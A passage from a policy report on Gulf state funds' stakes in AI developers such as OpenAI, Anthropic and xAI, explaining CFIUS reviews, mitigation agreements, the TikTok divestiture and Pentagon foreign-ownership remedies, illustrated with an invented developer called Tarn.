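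The value of G42's assurances is disputed. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, describes G42 as having built its infrastructure with Chinese partners such as Huawei and then promised to give up its Chinese holdings. The report cites press accounts suggesting that G42 hid its ties to Beijing by moving those holdings to a new investment firm. It also cites a press report that American intelligence officials believed G42 had supplied technology that China used to improve its missiles.

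CFIUS reviewed G42's plan to acquire shares in Cerebras, an American AI chip maker that competes with Nvidia. The review delayed Cerebras's stock market listing, and the companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares. Cerebras announced on March 31, 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the deal. The Senate Banking Democrats object to the clearance because of G42's history with China, but they mention no conditions on it, and any that CFIUS imposed are not in the public account of the case.

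By July 2025 Anthropic had changed its position on Gulf investors. In a staff memo obtained by Wired, Dario Amodei wrote that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the region's capital, and that Anthropic could limit the danger by accepting only "purely financial" investment. He admitted that the decision would probably enrich dictators. He also worried that the prospect of further funding rounds could give the investors some soft power over the company, so he proposed seeing how much it could raise without making concessions.

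### Stakes in three competing developers

MGX is the largest of the Gulf investors. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched, and aims for it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala and G42 founded it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs both MGX and G42.

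MGX has also raised money from other investors. Its first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments and had already invested in 14 companies, according to Varghese in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. If MGX manages the fund, an investor in it could not rely on the advisory-board rule for limited partners, because the rule requires a general partner that is not foreign.

The table lists the Gulf stakes reported by Semafor and Varghese in the three developers. The dollar figures are totals for each funding round, and Gulf funds supplied only part of the money.

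| Fund | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment | Co-led a $30 billion round, joined one of $65 billion, bought more in the public share sale | Joined a $20 billion round |
| QIA (Qatar) | None reported | Has invested | Has invested |
| HUMAIN (backed by Saudi Arabia's PIF) | None reported | None reported | Has invested |

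xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and MGX's directors reviewed an investment in SpaceX in October 2026, after its own public offering.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fund had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its stake at the closing price on November 19. The stake must be worth more than that, since the gain excludes what MGX paid. MGX said it bought in several rounds for a commercial reason, to keep its average price attractive.

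Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered investors Class A stock with one vote a share, so the new shares that MGX bought in the public sale carry votes. Class N shares, which have no votes, belong mainly to "strategic business partners" and generally become voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. MGX's votes cannot outweigh the founders' special share or elect the directors whom Anthropic's trust chooses. Buying in a public offering also resembles the regulations' example of a passive purchase on the open market. However, a side agreement could still give a small holder a veto.

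Emirati investors were preparing to take a larger role in OpenAI. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported negotiations over a $30 billion round in October 2026. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞 then reported, in *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者*, that a group of Emirati investors including MGX had promised several billion dollars and would be the largest investor in a smaller round of up to $20 billion. SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing several hundred million dollars.

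On November 7, Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported the first payment. A Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), names Coatue and the fund manager T. Rowe Price among the investors in that installment. It lists the Emirati group only as an investor in the overall round, so the group's money may have been due later. OpenAI declined to comment.

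If the Emirati group consists of several state funds, CFIUS could consider their holdings together when deciding whether they control OpenAI. Funds that negotiate an investment jointly look more like investors who vote as a block than like unrelated investors, though joint negotiation alone would not prove that they have agreed on how to vote.

Neither Semafor nor Varghese reports a CFIUS filing, a security condition or any special shareholder rights for MGX's stakes in the three developers. The stakes may be passive, leaving the parties nothing to file, or CFIUS may have reviewed some of them confidentially. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm from the public record that MGX has none of the three rights, and the same is true of QIA and HUMAIN.

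### Could a passive stake still do harm?

The legal test covers formal rights, but critics worry mostly about influence that doesn't depend on them. A developer that expects to ask the same fund for money next year has a reason to keep it happy now, even if the fund never asks for anything. Removing clauses from a term sheet does not address this influence, which is the soft power Amodei described in his memo.

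The pressure on a developer depends on how badly it needs its next funding round. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can refuse any single investor. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash, and expects it to need more. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give $417 billion for future leases of computing and infrastructure, which is probably a narrower measure. Anthropic may be able to pay much of this from revenue, and it can now sell shares to the public.

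OpenAI looks more exposed. It had postponed its public offering, and it cut the size of its funding round after AI stocks fell, according to 凤凰网. The Emirati group was about to become the largest investor when other money was harder to find. Still, OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, and SoftBank, Sequoia and other large investors joined the new round, so losing one backer would have hurt the company but not necessarily put it out of business.

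*阿联酋投资者将成OpenAI最大投资方，主权基金入场* (2026), a Chinese business commentary by 头部财经, argues that whoever supplies the most money gains influence over where a developer builds data centers and which markets it serves first. It offers no evidence that this has happened at OpenAI. Sam Altman appeared with senior Emirati officials in Abu Dhabi the same week to announce a plan for using OpenAI's technology in energy production. This is circumstantial support for the argument, but the two sides may simply have had several kinds of business with each other.

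A data center's location matters for security because any computer that runs a model needs a copy of its weights. If Tarn served its Gulf customers from machines in Abu Dhabi, its most valuable files would be under another government's jurisdiction, whatever rights the fund had as a shareholder. Investment screening would only partly address this. A promise to build abroad could suggest that the fund was not investing passively, and the fund would then lose the 10 percent exception. But CFIUS could still review the stake only if it came with control or one of the three rights. The United States controls such projects mainly by licensing chip exports. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

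The Senate Banking Democrats charge that Emirati money may have influenced the American officials who are supposed to screen it. They report that four days before President Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance using World Liberty's digital currency. The Democrats' report lists ten policy actions that benefited the Emirates, including the clearance of G42's Cerebras stake, the Known Investor program, the permission to buy chips and MGX's 15 percent stake in TikTok's US business.

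The order of these events does not prove that one caused the other, and the report, written by the President's political opponents, describes only a possible "pay to play" scheme. Some of the actions also have ordinary explanations. The Known Investor program is open to frequent investors from other countries, and the administration withdrew the Biden-era chip rule for every country, not just the Emirates. The payments would be a serious problem even if they did not lead to any of these actions. Whether a stake is harmless depends partly on whether officials would act if it stopped being passive, and the public has less reason to trust that they would if the fund's chairman is also the President's business partner.

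Another worry is that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX, which has invested in three competing developers. At its October 2026 meeting, MGX's board noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which were preparing for possible listings. Investors may receive such figures without losing their passive status. But a fund that receives private accounts from several rivals can compare them, which none of the rivals can do. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42, which has AI ambitions of its own. The passive-stake test does not address this because it covers an investor's rights in only one company at a time. The fund's advantage shrinks once a developer is listed and has to publish its accounts.

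In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) objects on moral grounds. He points out that Anthropic's policy paper in May, which argued that democracies must lead in AI and authoritarian governments must not, left out Abu Dhabi's share in the company. This is a fair complaint about consistency, but it does not show that Abu Dhabi has influenced anything Anthropic does. Amodei had accepted part of this criticism in his memo a year earlier, but defended the investment as necessary to compete. MGX said that its money would expand computing capacity for Claude, Anthropic's model, and support research on safety and on how models produce their answers.

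There is little evidence that these shareholdings have caused harm. The Senate report contains no case of a Gulf fund using its shares in an AI developer to obtain model technology or change a decision. Its strongest allegation about leaked technology concerns G42's dealings as a company, not as a shareholder. The stakes arguably even restrain Abu Dhabi, because a fund with a $20 billion gain in a single American company has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington. But CFIUS has no jurisdiction over a truly passive stake, so the government would have to use sanctions or some other law to freeze it.

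## What do mitigation agreements require of a company?

A state fund that asks for a board seat or access to private technical information is no longer a passive investor, and CFIUS may attach conditions to its stake. CFIUS usually sets these conditions in a mitigation agreement, which can bind the company for years after the deal closes. The agreement can specify where the company stores its data, who may hold certain jobs and which foreigners may visit its offices. The best-known draft, for the video app TikTok, never took effect, largely because officials doubted they could tell whether the company was complying.

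### From a finding of risk to a signed contract

Before CFIUS can demand conditions, it needs credible evidence of a security risk and must find that other laws do not adequately address that risk. The conditions must resolve the risk. CFIUS's published standard also requires that they be likely to work and that officials be able to verify the company's compliance.

The Treasury Department names at least one other agency with an interest in the deal, and the agencies negotiate with the investor and the American company. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), CFIUS may now give the parties as little as three business days to reply to each draft agreement. Parties who need longer often withdraw their filing and submit it again.

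Agency officials sign mitigation agreements for the government. Seven agencies signed the agreements that cleared deals notified in 2025. The agreements are binding because CFIUS can enforce them under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the statute that governs the committee. A company that breaks one risks fines and a new review. CFIUS can also impose conditions by order, without the parties' consent.

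### The usual clauses

CFIUS keeps individual agreements confidential, so outsiders know the clauses mainly from general lists. CFIUS's July 2026 risk guide includes sample terms. Tuesley, Skerry and colleagues (2026), in *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance*, expect the guide to help buyers and sellers discuss likely conditions before they sign a deal.

Many agreements require the company to appoint people who answer partly to the government. A security officer supervises day-to-day compliance, and a security director may sit on the board. The government approves both. CFIUS expects them to meet officials without other company representatives present and to act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest of the United States. These appointments make it harder for an investor to influence the company secretly, and they give officials a contact there.

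To protect technology and personal data, the company may have to separate its computer networks, restrict sensitive systems to authorized staff and limit what it discusses with the investor. If Tarn, the invented developer, gave its state fund a board seat, an agreement could bar the fund's director from seeing chip designs or users' conversations. An agreement may also require reviews of source code, the instructions that programmers write, to find weaknesses that someone has planted in a product.

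Rules on location and staff reduce the chance that a foreign government or a planted employee can gain access to something sensitive. According to the CFIUS annual report, agreements made in 2025 required companies to keep certain facilities and equipment in the United States, bar categories of people from particular posts, and get approval before foreign nationals visited. Some companies also had to ask before moving stored data.

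A supply guarantee is meant to keep a foreign owner from cutting off the government's supply. The company promises to keep selling a product for a set period and to consult officials before dropping a line of business. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis has seen more of these agreements in which the Pentagon is the monitor.

Outside monitors and auditors check compliance with the other clauses, and the company must report its own suspected violations. Agreements also commonly require government approval before the investor buys more shares or gains new rights. Otherwise, an investor could accept strict terms for a small stake and then enlarge it.

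### Why officials rejected Project Texas

TikTok has more than 170 million American users. Its recommendation algorithm chooses each user's videos based on what they have watched, followed and commented on. According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the algorithm belonged to TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, which developed it in China and is subject to Chinese laws that require help with intelligence work. American officials feared that the Chinese government would collect users' data and secretly influence what users saw.

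In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the assets behind TikTok's American service. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so the Biden administration could look for a solution short of a sale. The two sides negotiated through 2021 and 2022.

The resulting plan, Project Texas, contained most of the clauses described above. TikTok would store American users' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code, according to Fortune (2026). Debevoise's *National Security Update* (2024) adds that a separate American entity would hold the data, the software company Oracle would oversee storage and security, and the plan would include a way to shut the app down temporarily.

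Officials held dozens of meetings and considered scores of drafts but refused to sign an agreement with TikTok, according to a D.C. Circuit ruling (2024) quoted by the Yale Journal on Regulation. According to the ruling, they objected that the agreement would have let ByteDance keep access to some protected data through "limited access protocols" and let TikTok and Oracle send it other, exempted data. This was hard to fix because TikTok's own witnesses said that cutting off data sharing with the global platform would make the American app uncompetitive. Officials also doubted that they had the visibility and staff to monitor TikTok's promises, and they did not trust ByteDance to keep them.

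TikTok argued that the agreement would have dealt with the danger with less harm to free speech than a forced sale. The court accepted that it would have reduced the risk somewhat, but refused to overrule the officials who found that insufficient. Because the judges deferred to the government and did not test the safeguards themselves, the ruling is weak evidence that Project Texas would have failed. It is better evidence that mitigation agreements depend heavily on trust. The less officials trust an owner, the more they have to check, and they thought TikTok was too large and too closely tied to its parent to check properly.

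### The 2024 statute and the joint venture

Congress then required TikTok to separate from ByteDance rather than operate under supervision. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024 made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the President had to determine that it would end foreign adversary control of the app and rule out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any data-sharing agreement.

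The Supreme Court upheld the statute two days before the deadline, relying on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China. The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but Trump delayed enforcement for about a year, until January 23, 2026, the last date Chain Store Age reported. In September 2025 he signed an order declaring a proposed joint venture a qualified divestiture, according to TechInformed.

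The joint venture began on January 22, 2026. The ownership shares come from a staff memo reported by Fortune (2025).

| Owner | Share of the US venture |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American investment firm | 15% |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi state fund | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

Americans hold a majority of the seven board seats at TikTok's US venture. Oracle's American cloud stores the user data, and the venture is responsible for retraining, testing and updating the recommendation algorithm, according to BGR's *TikTok In America Is Now US-Owned With Major Changes Coming* (2026). BGR reported before the deal closed that ByteDance would control one board seat. If it does, ByteDance is not a passive investor under CFIUS's definition.

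Fortune found that the venture largely follows Project Texas, with ownership as the main difference. ByteDance can no longer outvote all the other owners combined. But officials had called many of the same practical safeguards insufficient when ByteDance owned the whole company.

The main dispute is over the algorithm, which ByteDance licensed to the venture rather than sold. A sale could have run into China's export controls. The statute's wording supports critics of the license, because a company that keeps using its former parent's algorithm seems likely to need some cooperation from that parent. Retraining the algorithm on American data changes what it has learned about users but does not necessarily replace ByteDance's design or code.

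The strongest argument for the license is that the venture can run and change its own copy of the code without ByteDance's help. If the venture received the complete code and has engineers who understand it, the license works much like a sale. If it depends on ByteDance for updates, or ByteDance can withdraw the license, ByteDance keeps some influence regardless of its voting share. Public accounts of the deal do not show which is the case. The statute leaves the decision to the President, who has already approved the arrangement, so critics have few ways to force an answer.

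### How often CFIUS imposes conditions

Most deals go through without an agreement. CFIUS cleared 41 of 286 notices with mitigation in 2022, 35 of 239 in 2023 and 16 of 209 in 2024, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026). In 2025 it was 15 of 207. The share fell from about 15 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025. The latest CFIUS table gives 233 notices for 2023, which barely changes that year's share. Counted by separate deals instead of notices, the 2025 share was about 9 percent.

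CFIUS also publishes a broader count, which was 25 notices in both 2024 and 2025. It includes temporary measures during a review and conditions on abandoned deals. An abandoned deal may still need conditions because the investor may already own the shares, and officials want protection until it sells them. Kirkland & Ellis and Dechert break the count down as follows.

| Type of measure | 2024 | 2025 |
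|---|---|---|
| Agreement that let a deal proceed | 16 | 15 |
| Agreement after the parties abandoned a deal | 1 | 2 |
| Other conditions on an abandoned deal | 6 | 5 |
| Temporary measures during a review | 1 | 3 |

The 2024 figures add up to 24. The missing notice is probably the one that led to a presidential order that year about land near an Air Force base. The first row is the better guide to how often an investor can expect to be bound by an agreement.

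CFIUS monitors old mitigation agreements along with new ones. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2024 that the number of agreements had grown about fourfold in a decade. CFIUS was monitoring 234 at the end of 2025, down from 242 a year earlier.

### The policy against open-ended agreements

The White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025) promised to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements for investments from adversary countries. It favors conditions with an end date, so a company might, for example, sell a sensitive division instead of promising to guard it forever.

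Companies complain that agreements are expensive to run and that some are no longer needed. Colin Costello, a lawyer who represented the intelligence agencies at CFIUS from 2016 to 2020, told MLex (2026) that the administration wants to review "zombie" agreements, whose original risk has faded or is now covered by another law. Ending them would give officials more time to monitor the agreements that still matter. Officials also have much less to monitor when a company has completed a sale than when it has promised to follow certain rules.

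The case against the policy is that some risks last as long as the investment. For example, a foreign director attends meetings every few months for as long as the fund keeps its board seat, and the company cannot end that access with a single action. MLex also suggests that companies may become less careful if officials inspect them less often, and that some risks may go without any safeguard.

The policy's effect so far is hard to see. The fall in mitigated clearances began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and Dechert finds no proof that the policy caused the later decline. The number of active agreements has also fallen, which Pillsbury (2026) suggests may be an early result of the policy, although CFIUS ended fewer agreements in 2025 (23) than in 2024 (25).

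A one-time fix would work best for an AI developer when the danger comes from a part of the company that can be separated, such as a unit that does defense work. It would do little to reduce the danger from an investor with continuing access to a company that trains a new model every few months. If officials are not allowed to supervise such an investor indefinitely, they have more reason to insist on a passive stake or refuse the deal.

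### What officials could check at an AI developer

Suppose CFIUS lets Tarn's state fund take a board seat under a mitigation agreement. Some clauses would leave records that an inspector could examine, and others would leave almost none.

| Clause | What an inspector could examine | What the inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn stores its weights only on listed computers in the United States | Machines, storage records and network traffic | A copy on an unlisted machine |
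| Only named employees may open the weights | Access logs | Misuse by a named employee |
| The fund's appointees have no accounts on Tarn's systems | Account lists | A colleague who shows them a screen |
| Tarn keeps supplying its model to a US agency | Whether the service runs and passes regular tests | A plan to end it later |
| Nobody plants hidden behavior in the model | Code, training records and test results | Behavior that the tests do not trigger |
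| Staff tell the fund nothing about training methods | Emails, calendars and visitor records | A private conversation |

Weight storage is probably the easiest requirement to check. The files are very large, so copying them out of the company should show up in network records, and the cloud provider can confirm where it keeps them. Access logs are useful only if Tarn's administrators cannot alter them, so an outside monitor should hold a copy. Even then, an inspector could confirm that the known copies of the weights are in the right place but could not prove that no others exist.

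Code review would tell officials less about Tarn than about an ordinary software company, because much of a model's behavior comes from its weights, which nobody can read line by line the way programmers read source code. Reviewers of TikTok's retrained algorithm face a similar difficulty.

Limits on what employees tell an investor are the hardest terms to enforce. An engineer might need only five minutes over dinner to explain a training method that took Tarn a year to find. An agreement can require a security officer to attend meetings with the fund and approve its visits. Officials can check that this happened, but not what an engineer says after work. In the TikTok case, some of the evidence about contact with ByteDance came from former employees and from recordings of internal meetings that reached the press. A protected way for staff to report violations might therefore strengthen a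 developer's agreement more than another audit would.

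## How do proxy boards and special security agreements shut out a foreign owner?

A company that wants classified work from the US government has to pass a test of its foreign ties, whether or not CFIUS has reviewed its investors. CFIUS attaches conditions to deals, while this test can make access to classified information depend on changing who runs the company. The mildest remedy is a written promise by the directors. Under the most severe, American citizens approved by the government cast the foreign owner's votes, and the owner keeps little more than the profits.

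### What counts as foreign ownership, control or influence

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the regime for defense contractors. To do classified work, a company needs a facility clearance, an official decision that it may handle classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreigner has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. The power may come from shares, a contract or influence over who joins the board, and it counts even if the foreigner has never used it.

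The regulation sets no minimum foreign shareholding. The company fills in a standard form about its foreign interests, and if it answers "yes" to any question, DCSA weighs eight factors together, including the sensitivity of the information, any record of espionage against American targets, and whether a foreign government owns part of the company. A "yes" does not disqualify the company. *FOCI and the SF-328* points out that the legal standard concerns the degree of foreign influence, and that many cleared companies have foreign shareholders.

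CFIUS needs a transaction to review, whereas DCSA's test starts when a company seeks a clearance. A company whose foreign shareholder bought in ten years ago has to answer the same questions as one that sold shares last month, and so does a company with no foreign shareholders that owes money to a foreign bank. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) says companies must also report a foreign contract that would bring in a substantial amount of their revenue. CFIUS has no power over an ordinary sales contract, but DCSA can ask a company to amend or end one. It can also ask the company to find other customers, pay off a problem loan or separate the division that does classified work.

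When a foreigner wants to buy a company that already has a security clearance, the CFIUS and DCSA reviews may run at the same time, on different timetables. The company must tell DCSA as soon as sale negotiations begin and propose a remedy for the foreign ownership. If the company and DCSA cannot agree on a remedy, DCSA may recommend a full CFIUS investigation. The company can keep its clearance while it negotiates the remedy in good faith, as long as nothing suggests that secrets are at risk. A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) that is applying for its first clearance must wait until its remedy is in place.

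### Five remedies, from mildest to most severe

The table combines the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations with DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, which describes the agency's standard documents. An outside director is a US citizen with a security clearance and no earlier connection to the company or its owner.

| Remedy, and when it fits | Who sits on the board, and who chooses them | What the foreign owner may still decide | Classified information the company may see |
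|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution: the foreigner cannot elect a director | The usual directors, chosen by the shareholders | It votes its shares like any other holder | No special limit |
| Security control agreement: the foreigner is entitled to a director but does not control the company | The foreigner's representative and at least one outside director, whom DCSA approves | It votes its shares and has a voice through its director | No special limit |
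| Special security agreement: the foreigner controls the company | Three outside directors, whom DCSA approves; one or two cleared officers of the company; one or two representatives of the owner | It keeps its ownership rights and a voice in the business, but not a board majority, and the outside directors monitor its decisions | Secret and below; the most sensitive categories may need a special finding |
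| Proxy agreement: the foreigner controls the company | Three cleared US citizens, whom DCSA approves, hold the owner's votes; only they may elect other directors | It may refuse a sale of major assets, a pledge of assets or shares, a merger, dissolution or a bankruptcy filing | No special limit |
| Voting trust: the foreigner controls the company | As under a proxy agreement, with three trustees who also take legal title to the shares | The same five refusals | No special limit |

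A company whose foreign owner gives up its votes under a proxy agreement gets more access to secrets than one whose owner keeps them under a special security agreement. The difference applies to "proscribed information", which covers top-secret material, intelligence compartments, special access programs, communications security and nuclear weapons data. Before a company under a special security agreement can have this information, the government must usually make a "national interest determination" that the access is consistent with national security. The Director of National Intelligence, the Energy Department or the National Security Agency must also agree if the information is theirs. In 2018 Congress removed the requirement for a determination for some companies with owners in closely allied countries.

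Foreign states have another reason to accept a proxy agreement. The eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* states that proxy agreements and voting trusts can cancel out control by a foreign government, but doesn't say this about special security agreements. A state fund that bought the whole of a contractor doing top-secret work would probably need a proxy agreement or voting trust.

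Few companies end up with a proxy board or special security agreement. According to *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide from the compliance firm ISI, the most common remedy is a special board resolution, which does not change the board's membership.

### Inside a special security agreement

If a foreign company buys all of an American firm that writes classified software, and DCSA accepts a special security agreement, the firm's board will have five to seven members. At most two of them will represent the owner. The three outside directors are a majority on a board of five, but they need the vote of one company officer on a board of seven.

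The foreign owner's representatives are excluded from the government security committee, a permanent committee of the board that oversees classified and export-controlled work. Its members are the outside directors and the board's officers who hold security clearances. The committee must ensure that the firm investigates security violations promptly and reports them. Its main adviser is the facility security officer, who manages daily security. Managers need the committee chair's approval to appoint or replace that officer.

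A week-long visit to the American firm by one of the owner's engineers shows how the other controls work. The committee decides how much notice the owner must give, though a proxy agreement has no category of routine visits by the owner. The technology control plan determines where the engineer may go, and it can require a distinctive badge, an escort and separate work areas. After the visit, the electronic communications plan governs the engineer's emails, phone calls and video meetings with the firm. It includes a network diagram showing which systems the owner may share and which it must not be able to reach.

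The firm and its owner generally cannot work at the same address. If the owner supplies services such as payroll or computing, the firm must write another plan to cover them and get DCSA to approve it.

For an AI developer, the technology control plan might be the most disruptive of these documents, because it also restricts the company's own employees who are not US citizens. Leading developers recruit researchers from all over the world, so they would probably have to give classified projects to a separate team that could not freely consult some of the people who built the model.

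DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year to discuss violations, practical problems and whether the controls need changing. The chair also submits an annual report that must describe every breach, deliberate or accidental, and any change in ownership or key managers. The agreement expires after five years.

BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of Britain's largest defense company, has long worked under a special security agreement. The group has still grown in the United States. Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) lists the group's $5.5 billion purchase of Ball Aerospace among the CFIUS and FOCI matters that one of the law firm's partners has handled.

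Leonardo DRS, an American maker of defense electronics, has worked under FOCI agreements since an Italian group, now called Leonardo, bought it in 2008. It is also listed on the stock market (Leonardo DRS, 2026), so such agreements do not rule out a listing, which matters for AI developers that are going public. Both cases are good evidence that foreign owners will accept these terms, but not that the barriers hold, because the work behind them is secret.

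### To whom the directors answer

DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* tells outside directors, proxy holders and trustees to act in the company's best interests, but consistently with US national security concerns. The Defense Security Service (2009), as DCSA was then called, was blunter in its older guidelines and expected them to "represent the national security interests of the United States". But company law requires directors to be loyal to the company and its shareholders, and when a company is wholly foreign-owned, its only shareholder is the owner these directors are there to keep out.

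Directors' duties to the firm and to national security usually require the same decision, since a contractor that loses its clearance loses its classified contracts. They conflict when the safer choice costs more. For example, the owner might offer the firm cheap space in the owner's data centers. Accepting would save the firm $20 million a year, but might let the owner's technicians reach its systems. DCSA's wording appears to put security first, but it offers little guidance when the saving is large and the risk is small and hard to measure.

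This problem is harder for proxy holders because they make nearly every decision an owner would normally make. The owner can refuse a merger, but it cannot replace a chief executive who is losing its money. Neither kind of director has a special duty to the public, which matters for proposals to copy these boards for AI safety.

The regulation makes protecting classified information the "primary consideration", which leaves a gap at an AI developer. The weights of a commercial model are not normally classified, and the methods used to train it may not be export-controlled. Under a special security agreement, the owner's director could hear about both at an ordinary board meeting. A proxy agreement would close much of this gap by removing the owner's director from the board. Without one, the government would need a CFIUS condition or some other law to keep this information from the owner.

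### How the regime reaches AI developers

A developer can come under these rules by applying for a clearance or by becoming part of a company that already does classified work. SpaceX, a major military and intelligence contractor, bought xAI in early February 2026. Within days, Warren and Kim (2026), two Democratic senators, asked the Secretary of Defense whether SpaceX was subject to FOCI mitigation and whether the Pentagon had ever reviewed it. They cited press reports, based partly on court testimony, that Chinese investors had bought SpaceX shares through companies in the Caribbean.

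The senators acknowledged that no public information showed how much of SpaceX these investors owned or whether they had any influence over it. Small holdings with no rights might not amount to FOCI, since the test concerns power over the company. But DCSA cannot judge an investor's power without knowing who the investor is. The merger also matters for xAI's own backers. If its Gulf investors received SpaceX shares, they now own part of a company with far more sensitive government work.

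A developer can also sell to the Pentagon without seeing any classified information, and the traditional ownership checks do not cover such sales. Congress extended the checks to larger unclassified contracts in section 847 of the defense act for fiscal year 2020. According to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*, the Pentagon originally planned to finish the contracting rule in 2021. It published a proposed rule on May 7, 2026.

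Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2026), companies bidding for contracts above $5 million, and subcontractors above that value, would have to disclose any FOCI and their beneficial owners, the people or entities that ultimately own them. Officials could not award the contract until DCSA's system listed the company as eligible. A company with a risk it could fix would have to agree to a remedy and put it in place within 90 days of the award.

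The test for companies without a clearance is also wider than the traditional one. It covers a foreigner's power to influence the business in a way that could harm its performance of the contract, even if no sensitive information is involved.

The Pentagon estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 companies. It took the 3,774 companies that win such contracts in an average year, assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per winner, and multiplied the three numbers. The estimate is rough, but the increase would be large under any assumptions, since about 2,000 companies are now subject to FOCI requirements, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

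The exemption for commercial products and services probably matters more to AI developers than the $5 million threshold. A developer that sells the Pentagon the same chatbot it sells to everyone else would normally be exempt, unless a senior official decided that the contract posed a risk because of "sensitive data, systems, or processes". A model that reads personnel files or plans military supplies could easily fit that description. The Pentagon had not chosen the official when it published the proposal. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reports complaints from contract lawyers and procurement groups that the exemption is unclear.

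Contractors have mostly objected to the method. CODSIA (2026), a council of defense industry associations, supports the goal of protecting sensitive data. Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner* summarizes early comments that 90 days is unrealistic when DCSA's reviews often take 40 weeks or more. The eligibility requirement may be the bigger obstacle, because a slow review could hold up the award. Commenters also argued that it would defeat the purpose of "other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon uses to work quickly with companies outside the traditional defense industry, including many AI developers.

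In May, Covington expected a final rule before the end of the year (*Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*, 2026). Congress may meanwhile widen the requirement. By July, the Senate Armed Services Committee had added a clause to its annual defense bill that would lower the threshold from $5 million to $500,000.

### Tarn applies for a facility clearance

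Suppose Tarn's first state fund still holds 9 percent of the company, and the second fund buys 3 percent instead of the 4 it wanted. Foreign governments then own 12 percent of Tarn's shares through these funds, but have only 4.8 percent of the votes (12 of 250). An intelligence agency wants Tarn to adapt its model for analysts who handle top-secret reports, so Tarn applies for a clearance and lists both funds on the form.

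If the funds are passive, DCSA will probably accept a board resolution, which Holland & Knight considers more appropriate for small or passive foreign holdings. The American founders have 80 percent of the votes, so they can outvote both funds on any director. In the resolution, Tarn's board would name the funds, state the number and type of their shares, and certify that it can keep them away from classified information. The board would also promise not to give the funds any position that could influence the classified work, and would confirm every year that the resolution was still effective. Tarn could then do top-secret work without a national interest determination.

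If the first fund had the right to appoint a director, Tarn would need a security control agreement, even if the fund's stake stayed at 9 percent. Tarn would have to add at least one outside director, set up a government security committee and write the technology and communications plans.

The veto Tarn once considered giving the fund over the dismissal of a senior executive would be more dangerous. A Pentagon contract clause, *252.209-7002 Disclosure of Ownership or Control by a Foreign Government* (2022), covers companies in which a foreign government can control the "election, appointment, or tenure" of the officers. A veto over one dismissal might not meet that definition, but it is close enough that officials could ask whether it does. If DCSA found that the fund effectively controlled Tarn, it could require a special security agreement or a proxy agreement, even though the fund has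 only 3.6 percent of the votes. Tarn would do better to drop the veto before applying.

Tarn's customers could be a bigger obstacle to its clearance than its shareholders. If the first fund's government also bought 30 percent of what Tarn sold, a board resolution about shares would not remove that government's leverage as a customer. DCSA could ask Tarn to find other customers or move its classified work into a separate unit, and could refuse the clearance until Tarn did.

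## Do companies keep these agreements, and what happens when they do not?

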